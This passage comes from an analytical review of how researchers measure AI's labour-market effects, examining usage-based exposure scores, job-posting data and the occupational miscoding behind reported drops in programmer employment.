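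The doubling depends on the units, though. Yin and Ogut put every score on a common scale before running their regressions, so their estimates describe a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average). In these units, the estimate is the true effect times the correlation between the score and true exposure. That correlation is 0.71 in both examples, so a true effect of 10 per standard deviation comes out as 7.1 either way. Under this formula, an effect can look too small but never too large, and its sign can reverse only if the score tends to fall as true exposure rises.

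The formula also holds only if errors in the score are unrelated to anything else that affects jobs. This is doubtful for a score built from Claude's records, which lean heavily toward software work. If higher interest rates slowed software hiring after 2022, using such a score could make the estimate too large or change its sign.

### Ten scores in the same regression

Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the records matters by running the same regression with different scores. They used 13.1 million person-years from the ACS for 2015 to 2024 (a person-year is one person's answers in one annual survey). The regression compares employment before and after the end of 2022 using difference-in-differences, controlling for occupation, state, year and personal characteristics.

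They ran it with ten scores. Three were versions of observed exposure, five were occupations' shares of Claude conversations in different releases and channels, and two came from Copilot. The table shows seven of them. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the employment rate that goes with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
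| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Claude consumer use, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude consumer use, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Claude enterprise use, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

All ten estimates for the full period are negative and small. An estimate of −0.139 means about 14 fewer people in work out of every 10,000. Without the two reweighted scores, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. With them, the ratio is 22, mainly because one estimate is close to zero. Some of the 1.9-fold difference may also arise because the scores don't all cover the same occupations, so the regressions used between 8.6 million and 12.3 million of the person-years.

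Newer records can also make AI look more or less harmful, depending on how researchers turn them into a score. Replacing the December 2024 consumer data with the February 2026 data nearly doubles the estimate, from −0.116 to −0.222. But when Yin and Ogut put successive releases into the observed-exposure recipe instead, the estimate shrank from −0.113 to −0.083.

Use of Claude changed a lot between the first and last releases, and 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Coding has been shifting from the consumer service to the enterprise channel, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A programmer who made that switch would lower software's share of the consumer data without using AI any less.

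In a separate comparison, Yin and Ogut built observed exposure once from consumer records and once from enterprise records, and the estimates had opposite signs. For the three releases that have both channels, the estimates were −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076 with consumer records and +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055 with enterprise records. None of the enterprise estimates was statistically significant, and only one of the consumer estimates was significant at the 5% level, so the change of sign again shows little more than that the estimates are fragile.

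They argue that only the user base can explain the difference, because both channels run on the same models and the same classifier labels their conversations. But people also use the channels differently. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that just over half of Claude.ai conversations involved people learning or working through a task with Claude, while automated use dominated enterprise traffic. Since observed exposure gives automated use twice the weight, the channels could produce different scores even if their customers were identical.

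None of these estimates shows how AI affected employment. Excluding 2020 and 2021 shrinks the estimate for observed exposure from −0.139 to −0.003, though the estimates for Copilot and the latest consumer data remain. Yin and Ogut also report in the main text that all seven scores they tested passed the check for pre-trends, but in the appendix six of the seven fail. They treat the regressions as a test of the scores, and the results are much better suited to that than to measuring AI's effect on employment.

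### Reweighting to the workforce

To correct for the skew, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its representation ratio, which lowers scores for occupations over-represented in the records and raises them for the rest. For observed exposure, the estimate shrinks by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010. For Copilot, whose records are closer to the make-up of the workforce, it shrinks by 42% and remains statistically significant.

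The 93% figure is uncertain. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.08. That range includes a loss more than two-thirds as large as the original estimate.

The correction adjusts for which occupations appear in the records, but not for which tasks people in each occupation bring to the chatbot. If accountants mostly use Claude for the parts of their job that AI does best, accounting will look more exposed than it is, however many accountants are in the data. Yin and Ogut can't measure this bias because no survey of workers records time spent on the same list of tasks. They assume that it skews the estimate in the same direction as the imbalance between occupations, and conclude that the true effect lies between the original and reweighted estimates.

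That conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption. Suppose the biases are additive, the true loss is 6, the skew between occupations adds 3 and the choice of tasks adds 2. The original estimate is then 11 and the reweighted one is 8. The true loss is below both, because reweighting removes only one of the two errors that inflate the estimate. If the choice of tasks instead subtracted 2, the estimates would be 7 and 4, and the true loss would lie between them. The range contains the true effect only if the two biases have opposite signs and the one left after reweighting is the smaller. If both inflate the estimate, as the paper assumes, the true effect would be even closer to zero than the reweighted estimate.

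They expect Claude's records to over-represent highly exposed occupations, which makes λ greater than 1. Under their formula, this skew shrinks estimates toward zero, so correcting it by reweighting should have made the estimate larger in size. Instead, the estimate fell almost to zero. Either the reweighted score is a worse measure of exposure than the original, or the original estimate included something unrelated to AI that reweighting removed.

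The reweighted score may be misleading. Dividing by the ratio would make sense if a score rose in proportion to the number of conversations, but observed exposure gives a task no extra credit for use beyond a threshold. Programmers would still score 0.75 if Claude had half as many programming conversations, as long as their tasks stayed above the threshold. Yet dividing by their occupational group's ratio of 9.4 cuts their score to 0.08. Reweighting makes customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers the most exposed occupations, in place of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. The new top three are all large occupations that are rare in the records. A retraining programme that followed the reweighted scores would shift money towards them.

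The problem is clearest when the score is an occupation's share of conversations. Computer and mathematical occupations have 32% of conversations. Dividing by 9.4 gives 3.4%, which is their share of employment, so the corrected score contains no information about AI.

Reweighting also can't recover use that the records don't contain. Dividing an occupation's score of zero still gives zero, so the 30% of workers with no observed exposure keep that score even if they use ChatGPT every day. The same goes for work that has already disappeared. If a firm replaces its translators with another company's software, the translators' tasks may never show up in conversations with Claude. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better at showing where AI helps its users than where it replaces workers.

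Some instability also remains after the correction. Across estimates made with each of the five Claude releases in turn, reweighting removed 51% of the spread for employment, 32% for wages and 15% for labour force participation. The rest could come from changes in the tasks people bring to Claude or from errors in sorting conversations.

### Agreement with official job projections

Anthropic compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Anthropic called the relationship slight but took it as some validation of the new score, because the 2023 ratings alone showed no such link.

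Yin and Ogut repeated the test with reweighted scores. The difference in projected growth over the decade for one standard deviation of exposure fell 45%, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points. The margin of error around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.72, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Even the original link with government projections is weak support for the score, because agreeing with a forecast doesn't show that exposed occupations will lose jobs. Anthropic notes that past projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends. If that is also true of the current projections, the link may mean only that occupations with high observed exposure were already growing more slowly before chatbots existed.

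The result also depends heavily on whose records go into the score. In the same test, Yin and Ogut found that one standard deviation more exposure went with 1.50 points less projected growth when they used Copilot data and 1.74 points more when they used ChatGPT data, though the ChatGPT data distinguish only five broad groups of occupations. Workers' own reports of using AI at work gave 1.67 points more. Judging usage measures by whether they agree with the projections would therefore mean rejecting workers' own reports.

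Observed exposure and workers' reports may measure different things. Workers in growing professions could be quick to adopt AI, while automated use could be concentrated in shrinking professions. Checking this would require data on actual changes in employment rather than projections.

### The case for usage data

Anthropic defends its records mainly on the grounds of timing. It calls the measures in its index a "leading indicator" of AI's economic impact, since use has to spread before employment can change, and it expects the earliest effects where AI does the most work. Massenkoff and McCrory add that findings will be more reliable if researchers settle on a method before large effects appear than if they look for an explanation afterwards. The same method could use other companies' usage data, which would reduce its dependence on Claude's customers.

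The company doesn't claim that the records represent the whole workforce. In its June report, it acknowledges that the survey of Claude users is unrepresentative and that usage data provide limited information. Survey respondents in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to report that AI could do more of their work. They also gave higher estimates of that share than the exposure scores, perhaps because the survey reached people who use AI more than others in their occupations.

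Usage records can also reveal changes that surveys of workers would miss. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers are both near the top of Anthropic's ranking, yet Bick and colleagues found that only 30% of the representatives and 27% of the keyers used AI at work, about half of what the 2023 ratings would predict. Anthropic's score may be wrong about these jobs, or employers may be automating the work directly. The main tasks of customer service increasingly appear in the requests Anthropic receives from companies' software, and a representative whose employer has a chatbot answering customers may never use AI. A survey would count that person as a non-user, but the chatbot's conversations would appear in Anthropic's records if it ran on Claude.

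## The fall in job postings for AI-exposed occupations

Job postings show roughly whether employers want fewer people, which exposure ratings and chatbot logs cannot. US job openings have dropped by more than 30% since late 2022 while share prices have risen by more than 70%, according to Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, who study the Swedish labour market. Many commentators took this divergence as a sign that AI was replacing workers. The pattern across occupations looks just as suggestive, since postings fell more in occupations more exposed to AI between May 2022 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

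But that period starts six months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the fall may have come too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

### Postings before ChatGPT

In the New York Fed's event study, the gap in job postings between more and less exposed occupations opened before 2022 and levelled off after 2023. Liberty Street Economics reported similar results with other cutoffs for classing an occupation as highly exposed. The researchers also weighted occupations by their 2019 postings, so a pandemic boom in postings didn't increase an occupation's weight.

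Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, used 238 million postings, also from Lightcast, but grouped occupations by GPT-4's 2023 ratings of AI exposure. Postings for the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Both researchers work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer. But the New York Fed, using a different exposure score, found that exposed jobs began to fall behind even earlier. The two dates are compatible, because postings for exposed jobs could have kept rising until spring 2022, but more slowly than other postings.

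They also doubt that firms could have replaced staff so soon. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March 2023, and it released a business edition of ChatGPT that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

This argument weakens part of the case it is meant to support. If firms couldn't have replaced anyone before mid-2023, the lack of a break in late 2022 is very weak evidence about AI's effect, because no break should have been expected then. The levelling-off after 2023 is better evidence against a large effect, since some firms had the tools by then.

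Lodefalk and colleagues could separate the two dates more clearly because Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Using 4.6 million adverts from the public employment service's website, they found that postings began to fall in every exposure group straight after the rate rise. Postings in highly exposed occupations fell about 12% more than in the others. Their estimate of the further relative fall after ChatGPT's release was too imprecise to distinguish reliably from zero, so a modest fall is possible.

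The same researchers did find an effect in payroll records. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers, almost entirely because employers hired fewer of them. Job postings don't record who gets hired, so a shift from younger to older recruits might not show up in postings at all.

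Unemployment claims also suggest that the downturn in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that claims in those occupations began rising in early 2022.

### The interest-rate explanation

Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the fall to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which began in March 2022, just as postings peaked, and were the steepest in forty years. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms that rely on it put off hiring. This can explain a gap between occupations only if higher rates hurt exposed jobs more than others. The main evidence that they do is the mix of industries in which exposed people work. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of those in the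 least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed jobs also fell further in the hiring slump of early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause.

They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would look like a loss of jobs among young workers in particular. If an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, its 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size, because each gains as many people from below as it loses at the top.

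The timing fits the interest-rate explanation well, but the link to exposure is weaker. Knowing which sectors employ exposed workers doesn't show how much those sectors cut hiring when rates rise. The Fed was cutting rates in early 2020, so that slump shows that exposed jobs suffer in a downturn, but not how they respond to higher rates. The New York Fed's gap also opened before 2022, and rates had not yet risen by then.

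The Swedish results also cast doubt on the interest-rate explanation. Lodefalk and colleagues found no correlation between an occupation's exposure to AI and its sensitivity to interest rates. If that's right, higher rates could explain why Swedish postings fell across occupations from April 2022, but not why they fell 12% more in exposed ones.

Something else must have contributed, and the end of the pandemic boom is an obvious candidate. Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that US tech postings had more than doubled by early 2022, so some fall was likely regardless of interest rates or AI. Another candidate is a change in employers' demand for remote staff. In the British data that Henseke and colleagues analysed, the correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and the share of its full-time staff who mainly worked from home was 0.82, so it is hard to separate the effect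 of AI from that of demand for remote staff using adverts alone.

If higher interest rates explain the fall, postings for exposed occupations should have started to recover relative to the rest after the Fed began cutting rates in September 2024, and they later did. Researchers have since tested this explanation directly with payroll records.

### How ads become a series

All these studies use the number of job adverts to measure employers' demand for workers. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how the company's programs collect adverts from job boards and company websites, drawing on more than 220,000 current and past sources. The programs go back for up to 14 days, so counts for the most recent fortnight can be slightly low until late adverts are added.

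Lightcast then removes duplicate ads. It skips ads it has already collected from the same site, and compares the job title, employer and location of each new ad with those of ads from other sites over 60 days. This step removes up to 80% of the ads it collects, so a small error in the removal rate can cause a much larger error in the count. If the company collects a million ads and removes 80%, it keeps 200,000. If it mistakenly removes only 78%, it keeps 220,000, and demand seems to have risen by 10%.

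Finally, Lightcast assigns each posting to an occupation, using a written rule if one fits and a machine-learning model otherwise. In the invented example below, employers want 100 software developers in both years, and each row changes one step in the process.

| What changes | Why the count moves | Postings counted | Apparent change in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each job appears on five sites, and Lightcast removes four copies | 100 | None |
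| Scraping | A job board that alone carried 10 of the jobs blocks the program | 90 | −10% |
| Removing copies | Recruiters word 10 job titles differently on one site, so the copies no longer match | 110 | +10% |
| The 60-day limit | 20 jobs take longer than 60 days to fill, and employers advertise them again | 120 | +20% |
| Coding | 15 employers rename the job "AI engineer", and the model puts it in another occupation | 85 | −15% |

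Under the 60-day limit, slower hiring adds to the count, even though it normally suggests a weaker employer or a scarcer skill. In Lightcast's example, a firm runs the same ad on different sites every day for a year, and the ad is counted six times.

Difference-in-differences removes errors like these only if they change the counts for exposed and comparison occupations by the same proportion. That seems unlikely for errors in assigning job titles to occupations, because titles change faster in software than in plumbing, and exposed occupations include a lot of software jobs.

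Most of the companies don't publish how often they get the occupation wrong, according to the workforce news site Work Shift. Researchers have tested four public programs that do a similar job, using 65,645 job titles with known occupation codes from employers' filings. The programs found the right detailed occupation between 30% and 49% of the time. They use only the job title, and Lightcast may well do better. Many of the mistakes would also be harmless here, because a web developer misclassified as a software developer still counts as highly exposed.

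Putting postings in the wrong group makes the gap between exposed and other occupations look smaller. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and postings fell 20% in exposed occupations and not at all in the others. If a tenth of the postings in each group belong in the other, the measured fall will be 18% in the exposed group and 2% in the other, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 20.

Companies that track job postings also revise their past data. Lightcast reclassifies its whole archive every month with its newest software. This avoids a sudden jump when the software changes, but two studies of the same months can get different counts if they downloaded the data at different times. Indeed changed its seasonal adjustment in January 2021 and revised its earlier figures. The revised values may differ significantly from the originals, according to *Job Postings on Indeed in the United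 States* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service, FRED. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics stopped counting live adverts after July 2025 and now counts only new ones. The two measures can diverge with no change in demand for workers. If employers post 100 adverts a month and leave each up for two months, about 200 are live at any time. If they start taking adverts down after one month, the live count falls to about 100, while the number of new adverts stays the same.

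Seniority labels need particular scrutiny because the debate is largely about beginners. The New York Fed researchers found no clear divergence between junior and senior postings in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel, though junior postings levelled off sooner. Both studies used Lightcast's labels. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) explains that Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if the title or text clearly says so, and labels all others intermediate. The junior count therefore omits ads for first jobs that don't use a word like "junior". If employers mostly cut those jobs, neither study would have detected it.

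### Ads that don't lead to a hire

Lightcast warns that postings aren't the same as vacancies, and calls them a measure of "recruitment marketing". A warehouse that needs forty packers may run a single ad, and if it ran forty identical ones, the check for duplicates would merge them. Employers can also buy more ads than they have openings. One small manufacturer paid the job site ZipRecruiter $400 a month for three listings when it wanted to hire one person.

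Many jobs are filled without ever being counted as vacancies. Work Shift cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues using the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the US government's monthly survey of employers. More than 40% of hires were at establishments that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. Some of those employers must have opened, advertised and filled a job within the month, so the share of hires made without advertising is smaller than that figure.

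Employers also post ads for jobs they aren't trying to fill, often called ghost jobs. The best-documented estimate is that up to 21% of ads are ghost jobs, and it comes from *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024), which is also the source of the manufacturer example. Ng counts an ad as a ghost job if there's no vacancy now or in the near future, including ads that firms keep up just to collect the names of promising candidates.

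Ng based the figure on Glassdoor, where people review employers and describe their job interviews. In July 2024 he collected interview reviews of about 1,200 companies, including 269,347 reviews in English. He had GPT-4o label some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, then trained a smaller, cheaper language model on those labels to classify the rest. One review he cites as an example describes a slow process in which nobody asked about the applicant's competence or mentioned pay.

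The 21% figure measures how often an interview felt as if there was no job behind it. A company with a real vacancy could leave the same impression if its recruiter was disorganised, as could one that had already chosen an internal candidate. But reviewers had got into the hiring process, so an ad whose applicants never hear anything is unlikely to be counted. Ng had no record of whether anyone got the job. These errors push the figure in both directions, so it is best read as a sign that the problem isn't rare.

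He also cites the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a company that analyses career data, who said in a radio interview that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024. This is a different quantity, because a firm may intend to hire and then lose its budget or find nobody suitable. If the figures are right, they are more useful for studying trends, because postings that lead to no hire distort a trend only when their share changes. With 100 postings in each year, hires would have fallen from 80 to 50, or by more than a third, while the number of postings stayed flat.

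A third number, that about 30% of openings go unfilled, deserves much less weight. In *Watch Out for ‘Ghost Listings’ in the Jobs Forecast*, Crumley (2025) traces it to a résumé-writing company's reading of JOLTS. That survey counts openings on one day and hires over a month, and doesn't track individual openings. Work Shift's contributors knew of no analysis of how often ads lead to hires.

### Ads that AI helps to write

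AI can change the number of postings without changing the number of jobs. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Wiles and Horton's *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025). It took place on a website where businesses hire people for remote work such as programming or copy-editing. In June and July 2023 the site randomly offered some newly registered employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. The employer described the job in a sentence or two, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the full text, and the employer could then edit it. The experiment included 181,962 employers, according to Wiles and Horton's 2024 draft, *More, but Worse*.

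About three-quarters of those who got the offer took it. Employers with the offer spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they did not make more hires. The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. In MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles described some of them as just curious about who would apply. Posts written with AI were also more generic and 15% less likely to lead to a hire.

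The 15% drop is about what the extra posts alone would produce. If the number of posts rises from 100 to 119 and the number of hires stays the same, hires per post fall by 16%. The earlier draft argued that AI also hurt posts that would have been written anyway, because employers no longer bothered to spell out what they wanted.

The effect on a national series would probably be smaller. Only about a quarter of first-time employers on that site published a post they had started, so an easier form could raise that share a lot. Employers who had posted before published 92% of the posts they started. Even if AI led them to publish all of them, their posts would increase by only about 9%, though AI might also lead them to start more. Large companies with recruiting departments are presumably more like the experienced employers.

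AI-written ads have spread since then. In *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026), a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 40% of employers said they used AI to write job descriptions. If they use it mostly for office jobs, the AI-written ads will be concentrated in the occupations that researchers expect AI to hurt. For example, if real openings for exposed jobs fall from 100 to 85, but easier writing leads employers to post 19% more ads per opening, the count will be about 101 and the data won't show the loss.

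AI also makes the text of ads harder to interpret. Some researchers treat a mention of AI skills as a sign that the employer uses AI. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found ads that mention AI only in a notice that the company may use it to screen applicants. A program that searches for AI terms would count a nursing home with such a notice as an employer looking for AI skills. Ahn and Carollo compared their measure with a Census survey that asks firms directly about AI use and found a robust correlation across industries. This supports using the measure to compare industries, but it is weaker evidence that the measure is accurate for individual jobs.

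### Splitting the official count by occupation

JOLTS avoids most of the problems of scraping, because it asks employers how many openings they have. But it reports openings by industry and not by occupation, so it can't show whether programmers have fared worse than plumbers. Ahn and Carollo combined it with Lightcast to fill the gap. They estimate openings in occupation *o* in month *t* as

V(o,t) = Σ over industries *i* of [L(o,i,t) / L(i,t)] × V(i,t)

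where V(i,t) is the number of openings JOLTS reports for industry *i*, L(o,i,t) is the number of Lightcast postings for the occupation in that industry, and L(i,t) is the total number of Lightcast postings in the industry. If JOLTS reports 1,000 openings in finance and 30% of Lightcast's finance postings are for software developers, then finance has 300 openings for developers. The estimates for all occupations add up to the official total.

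The method cancels any error that inflates all of an industry's ads in the same proportion. If Lightcast doubled its count of every finance ad, each occupation's share of finance ads wouldn't change. Errors that differ between occupations within an industry remain, and can get larger. Suppose finance has 200 openings for developers and 800 for bank tellers. Firms advertise all the developer jobs online but only half the teller jobs, so Lightcast counts 200 and 400. Developers get a third of the 1,000 official openings, or 333. If banks later advertise every teller job online, Lightcast counts 200 and 800, the developers' share drops to a fifth, and their estimated openings fall 40%, from 333 to 200, even though their actual openings haven't changed.

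Miscoded titles, ghost jobs that are more common in some occupations, and extra AI-written ads for office work would all carry over in the same way. JOLTS could also count ghost jobs. Employers report whether a job could start within 30 days and whether they are actively recruiting, and Ng points out that an employer with a ghost job could answer yes to both.

Ahn and Carollo divide these openings by the number of unemployed people to measure labour market tightness. Tightness has been below its pre-pandemic level since 2023 for workers in highly exposed occupations and in industries that use a lot of AI, but has largely recovered for low-exposure workers. Ahn and Carollo take this as a sign that language models reduced demand for the first group. The postings used for the split fell before ChatGPT came out, so the doubts about timing apply here too. They also report that tightness for the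 highly exposed group has recently improved.

### Software developers in 2026

Indeed's data show a similar turn. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab's Guillermo Gallacher reported that US postings for software developers had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while postings overall had fallen 7%. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, whereas overall postings were roughly back to theirs.

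Software job postings show a steep fall when measured from 2022 but a recovery when measured from 2025. On an index where February 2020 is 100, they stood at about 63 in February 2025 and 72.5 in June 2026. They would have to rise another 38% to return to 100. Tech postings as a whole were above 200 at the peak of the boom.

Between May 2025 and May 2026, postings in other occupations also tended to recover more the more exposed the occupation was, the reverse of the pattern since 2022. Gallacher dates the software rebound from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Code and suggests that AI may have begun to create demand where it once reduced it. He notes that the timing doesn't prove this. Interest rates had also been falling, and an occupation that had lost so many postings might have recovered some of them anyway.

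Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some overlap. The recovery may therefore be offering little to beginners, although this too depends on how ads describe seniority. Employers were also adopting AI to write ads during this period, and the figures don't measure how many of the extra postings led to a hire.

The recovery may not have lasted. Rachitsky (2026) reported in November, in *State of the tech job market*, that demand for engineers had stalled. The report used data from TrueUp, which tracks openings worldwide at more than 9,000 tech companies. Indeed's figures cover US postings from all kinds of employers, so they may not show the same stall.

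### What an early gap leaves open

Despite these faults, postings remain one of the quickest ways to see hiring change. Employers usually advertise before they hire, so a slump can show up in postings months before it shows up in payrolls. Ads also describe the skills and tasks employers ask for in far more detail than most surveys do. A 2014 comparison by Georgetown University, cited by Work Shift, found that online ads and JOLTS moved together, but it was done long before AI could write ads. The data are reasonable to use for broad trends over a few months, but much less suited to measuring small differences between detailed occupations or between junior and senior jobs.

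The early start of the decline isn't enough to determine what kept the gap open. Suppose postings for exposed occupations were 20 points behind by the end of 2023 and stayed there for two years. If the gap would have stayed at 20 points without AI, AI had no effect on it. If the effects of interest rates and the post-pandemic correction were fading, and the gap would have narrowed to 5 points without AI, AI kept it 15 points wider. If the gap would have widened to 30 points without AI, AI kept it 10 points narrower.

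Comparing employers can reveal more than comparing dates. A March 2026 note from the Federal Reserve did this and found that AI adoption by firms and industries did not explain even a modest part of the overall slowdown in postings. The note looked only at total postings, so a firm that replaced its ads for copywriters with the same number for salespeople would show no change. Its economists acknowledge this limit and don't rule out that particular groups of workers are having a much harder time.

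Another way is to test a later change in the technology, as *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) does with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The paper uses nearly 194 million Lightcast job postings up to July 2026, linked to publicly listed companies. By that date, firms had tools that could do far more of a job than the chatbot of 2022. But the postings begin in January 2022, near the peak of the hiring boom, so they can't show how the same companies advertised in more ordinary times.

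## The reported collapse in computer programmer jobs

The CPS, unlike job adverts, shows how many people are in work. In March 2025 the Washington Post used it to report that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. Rogelberg (2025) repeated the findings in Fortune, in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*. The 12-month average number of programmers had fallen 27.5% since about 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The country had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980 and more than 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom, but only about half that peak number remained. Mark Muro of Brookings told the Post that the rise in programmers' unemployment looked, at least partly, like "an early, visible labor market effect of AI".

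Software developers, a far larger occupation, lost only 0.3% of their jobs over the same period, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Are Taking Computer Programming Jobs*. Developers also write code, so it would be strange for AI to eliminate more than a quarter of programmer jobs but almost no developer jobs. AI may have replaced people who only write code to order. Many of the missing programmers may also still be employed, but now counted as developers in the survey.

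### Two definitions

The Office of Management and Budget (2017) compiled the official definitions of both occupations. According to World Of Taxonomy's *15-1251 Computer Programmers*, computer programmers create, modify and test code, and "work from specifications drawn up by software and web developers". Software developers, according to World Of Taxonomy, analyse users' needs, design and develop software to meet them, and update existing software. The main difference is who decides what the program should do. Someone who spends a day designing a feature and the rest of the week coding it fits both definitions.

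The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its career guide that the jobs of programmers and developers overlap in some businesses. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand and colleagues, reprints the programmers' entry from the 2020–30 edition. The entry describes designing programs as typical work for developers, and then lists writing and debugging code as part of designing a program.

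*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) looks at how software developers and computer programmers describe their work. The Census Bureau publishes a sample of answers from the 2018 American Community Survey, along with the occupation its staff assigned to each person. They classified one person who gave their duties as "write code" as a software developer, and did the same for one who answered "computer programmer". They classified another, who answered "design and implement software", as a computer programmer. The answer "programming" appears under both occupations. These classifications aren't necessarily mistakes, because the staff also saw each person's job title, but if they are correct, the title must have determined the occupation.

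Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, also trained a model to sort the answers. It classified 73% of the 22 programmers' answers and 28% of the 101 developers' answers as programming. The second figure is probably too low because they deliberately kept phrases like "developing software" out of the programming class.

### From an answer to a code

Song and colleagues explain how the CPS assigns occupations. Coders work from a fresh description of the job only in a household's first and fifth months in the survey. In the other six months, the interviewer asks whether the person has changed employer or duties, and whether last month's description is still accurate. If nothing has changed, the person keeps the old code. Otherwise the coders start again and may choose a different code for the same work. Often one member of the household answers for another, and may call the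 same job "programmer" one year and "software engineer" the next. Some people therefore seem to change occupation when they haven't.

Random classification mistakes don't cancel out when one occupation is much larger than the other. Suppose there are 400,000 programmers and 2 million developers, and the survey's coders put 5% of each group in the other. They classify 20,000 programmers as developers and 100,000 developers as programmers, so the survey shows 480,000 programmers. If the error rate then falls to 2%, the count drops to 432,000. Programmer employment appears to have fallen by 10% and developer employment to have risen by 2.5%, although nobody has changed jobs.

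Household surveys seem to count too many programmers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, the CPS, a household survey, showed 387,000 programmers working full time for an employer in 2021. The Bureau's career guide, which relies mainly on a survey of employers, put the total at 185,700 in 2020, even including part-timers and the self-employed. Song and colleagues think managers are likely to classify jobs more accurately than workers. If so, about half of the people counted as programmers in the household survey actually work in another occupation, and many of them are probably developers. A small change in how these people describe their work could move a lot of them out of the programmer count.

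Employers can cause the same shift by changing job titles. A firm that renames its programmers "software engineers" moves them into the developer category, which includes that title. Promotions can also reduce the number of programmers. According to the Bureau's guide, some programmers become developers as they gain experience. If firms promote their programmers and don't hire new ones, the occupation shrinks even though no one has lost a job.

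According to Crane and Soto, programmers made up 0.288% of US employment in 2022 and developers made up 1.369%. The table shows what would happen if employers retitled 27.5% of programmers as developers, and compares the result with the changes in the news reports.

| Out of every 100,000 workers | Programmers | Developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 288 | 1,369 | 1,657 |
| After retitling alone | 209 | 1,448 | 1,657 |
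| After the reported changes | 209 | 1,365 | 1,574 |

If all the lost programmers had been retitled as developers, that alone would have raised the number of developers by 5.8%. The number of developers instead fell by 0.3%, so retitling can explain the whole loss of programmers only if the number of developers would otherwise have fallen by about 6%. That could have happened in a weak market for tech workers, but Crane and Soto don't measure how many people changed titles.

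Moving people between the two occupations doesn't change the last column, however many are moved. The two together lost about 5% of their jobs, and even that may slightly overstate the loss. Crane and Soto note that total employment in the CPS grew by only 0.3% between March 2023 and March 2024, compared with 1.2% in the government's survey of employers. An occupation that grew in line with the economy would therefore have seemed to lag by almost a percentage point in the CPS.

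### Britain's coding error

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) switched its household surveys to a new edition of the British occupational classification in January 2021. In July 2022 it announced that the switch had caused some answers to be given the wrong occupation codes, because the surveys mishandled extra details about a job. For example, the coding index has two entries for a financial accountant at a coal mine, which differ only in the word "qualified" but belong to different occupations.

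ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* (2022) classed 209 of the 412 detailed occupations as potentially highly affected, meaning that the mistake could have miscoded more than half of their cases. It could have miscoded between 5% and 50% of cases in another 90. These figures are upper limits. The ONS thought that most people had the right code, and that those who didn't had mostly been given the code for a similar job. It checked this with people who had been in the same job for at least a year and had answered the survey both before and after the switch. Correcting the error changed the size of the broadest occupational groups by between −0.2% and +0.3%.

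The ONS told researchers to treat the affected occupations with caution and to redo their analyses once it had corrected the data. It postponed the revised figures twice, then scheduled them for 11 July 2023 (ONS, 2023). They cover January 2021 to September 2022, ending two months before ChatGPT's release. Anyone who uses an old copy of the data to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release is mostly comparing miscoded figures with correct ones, and could mistake the correction for an effect of AI.

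The ONS has since consulted on revising the classification again, so British data may have another break.

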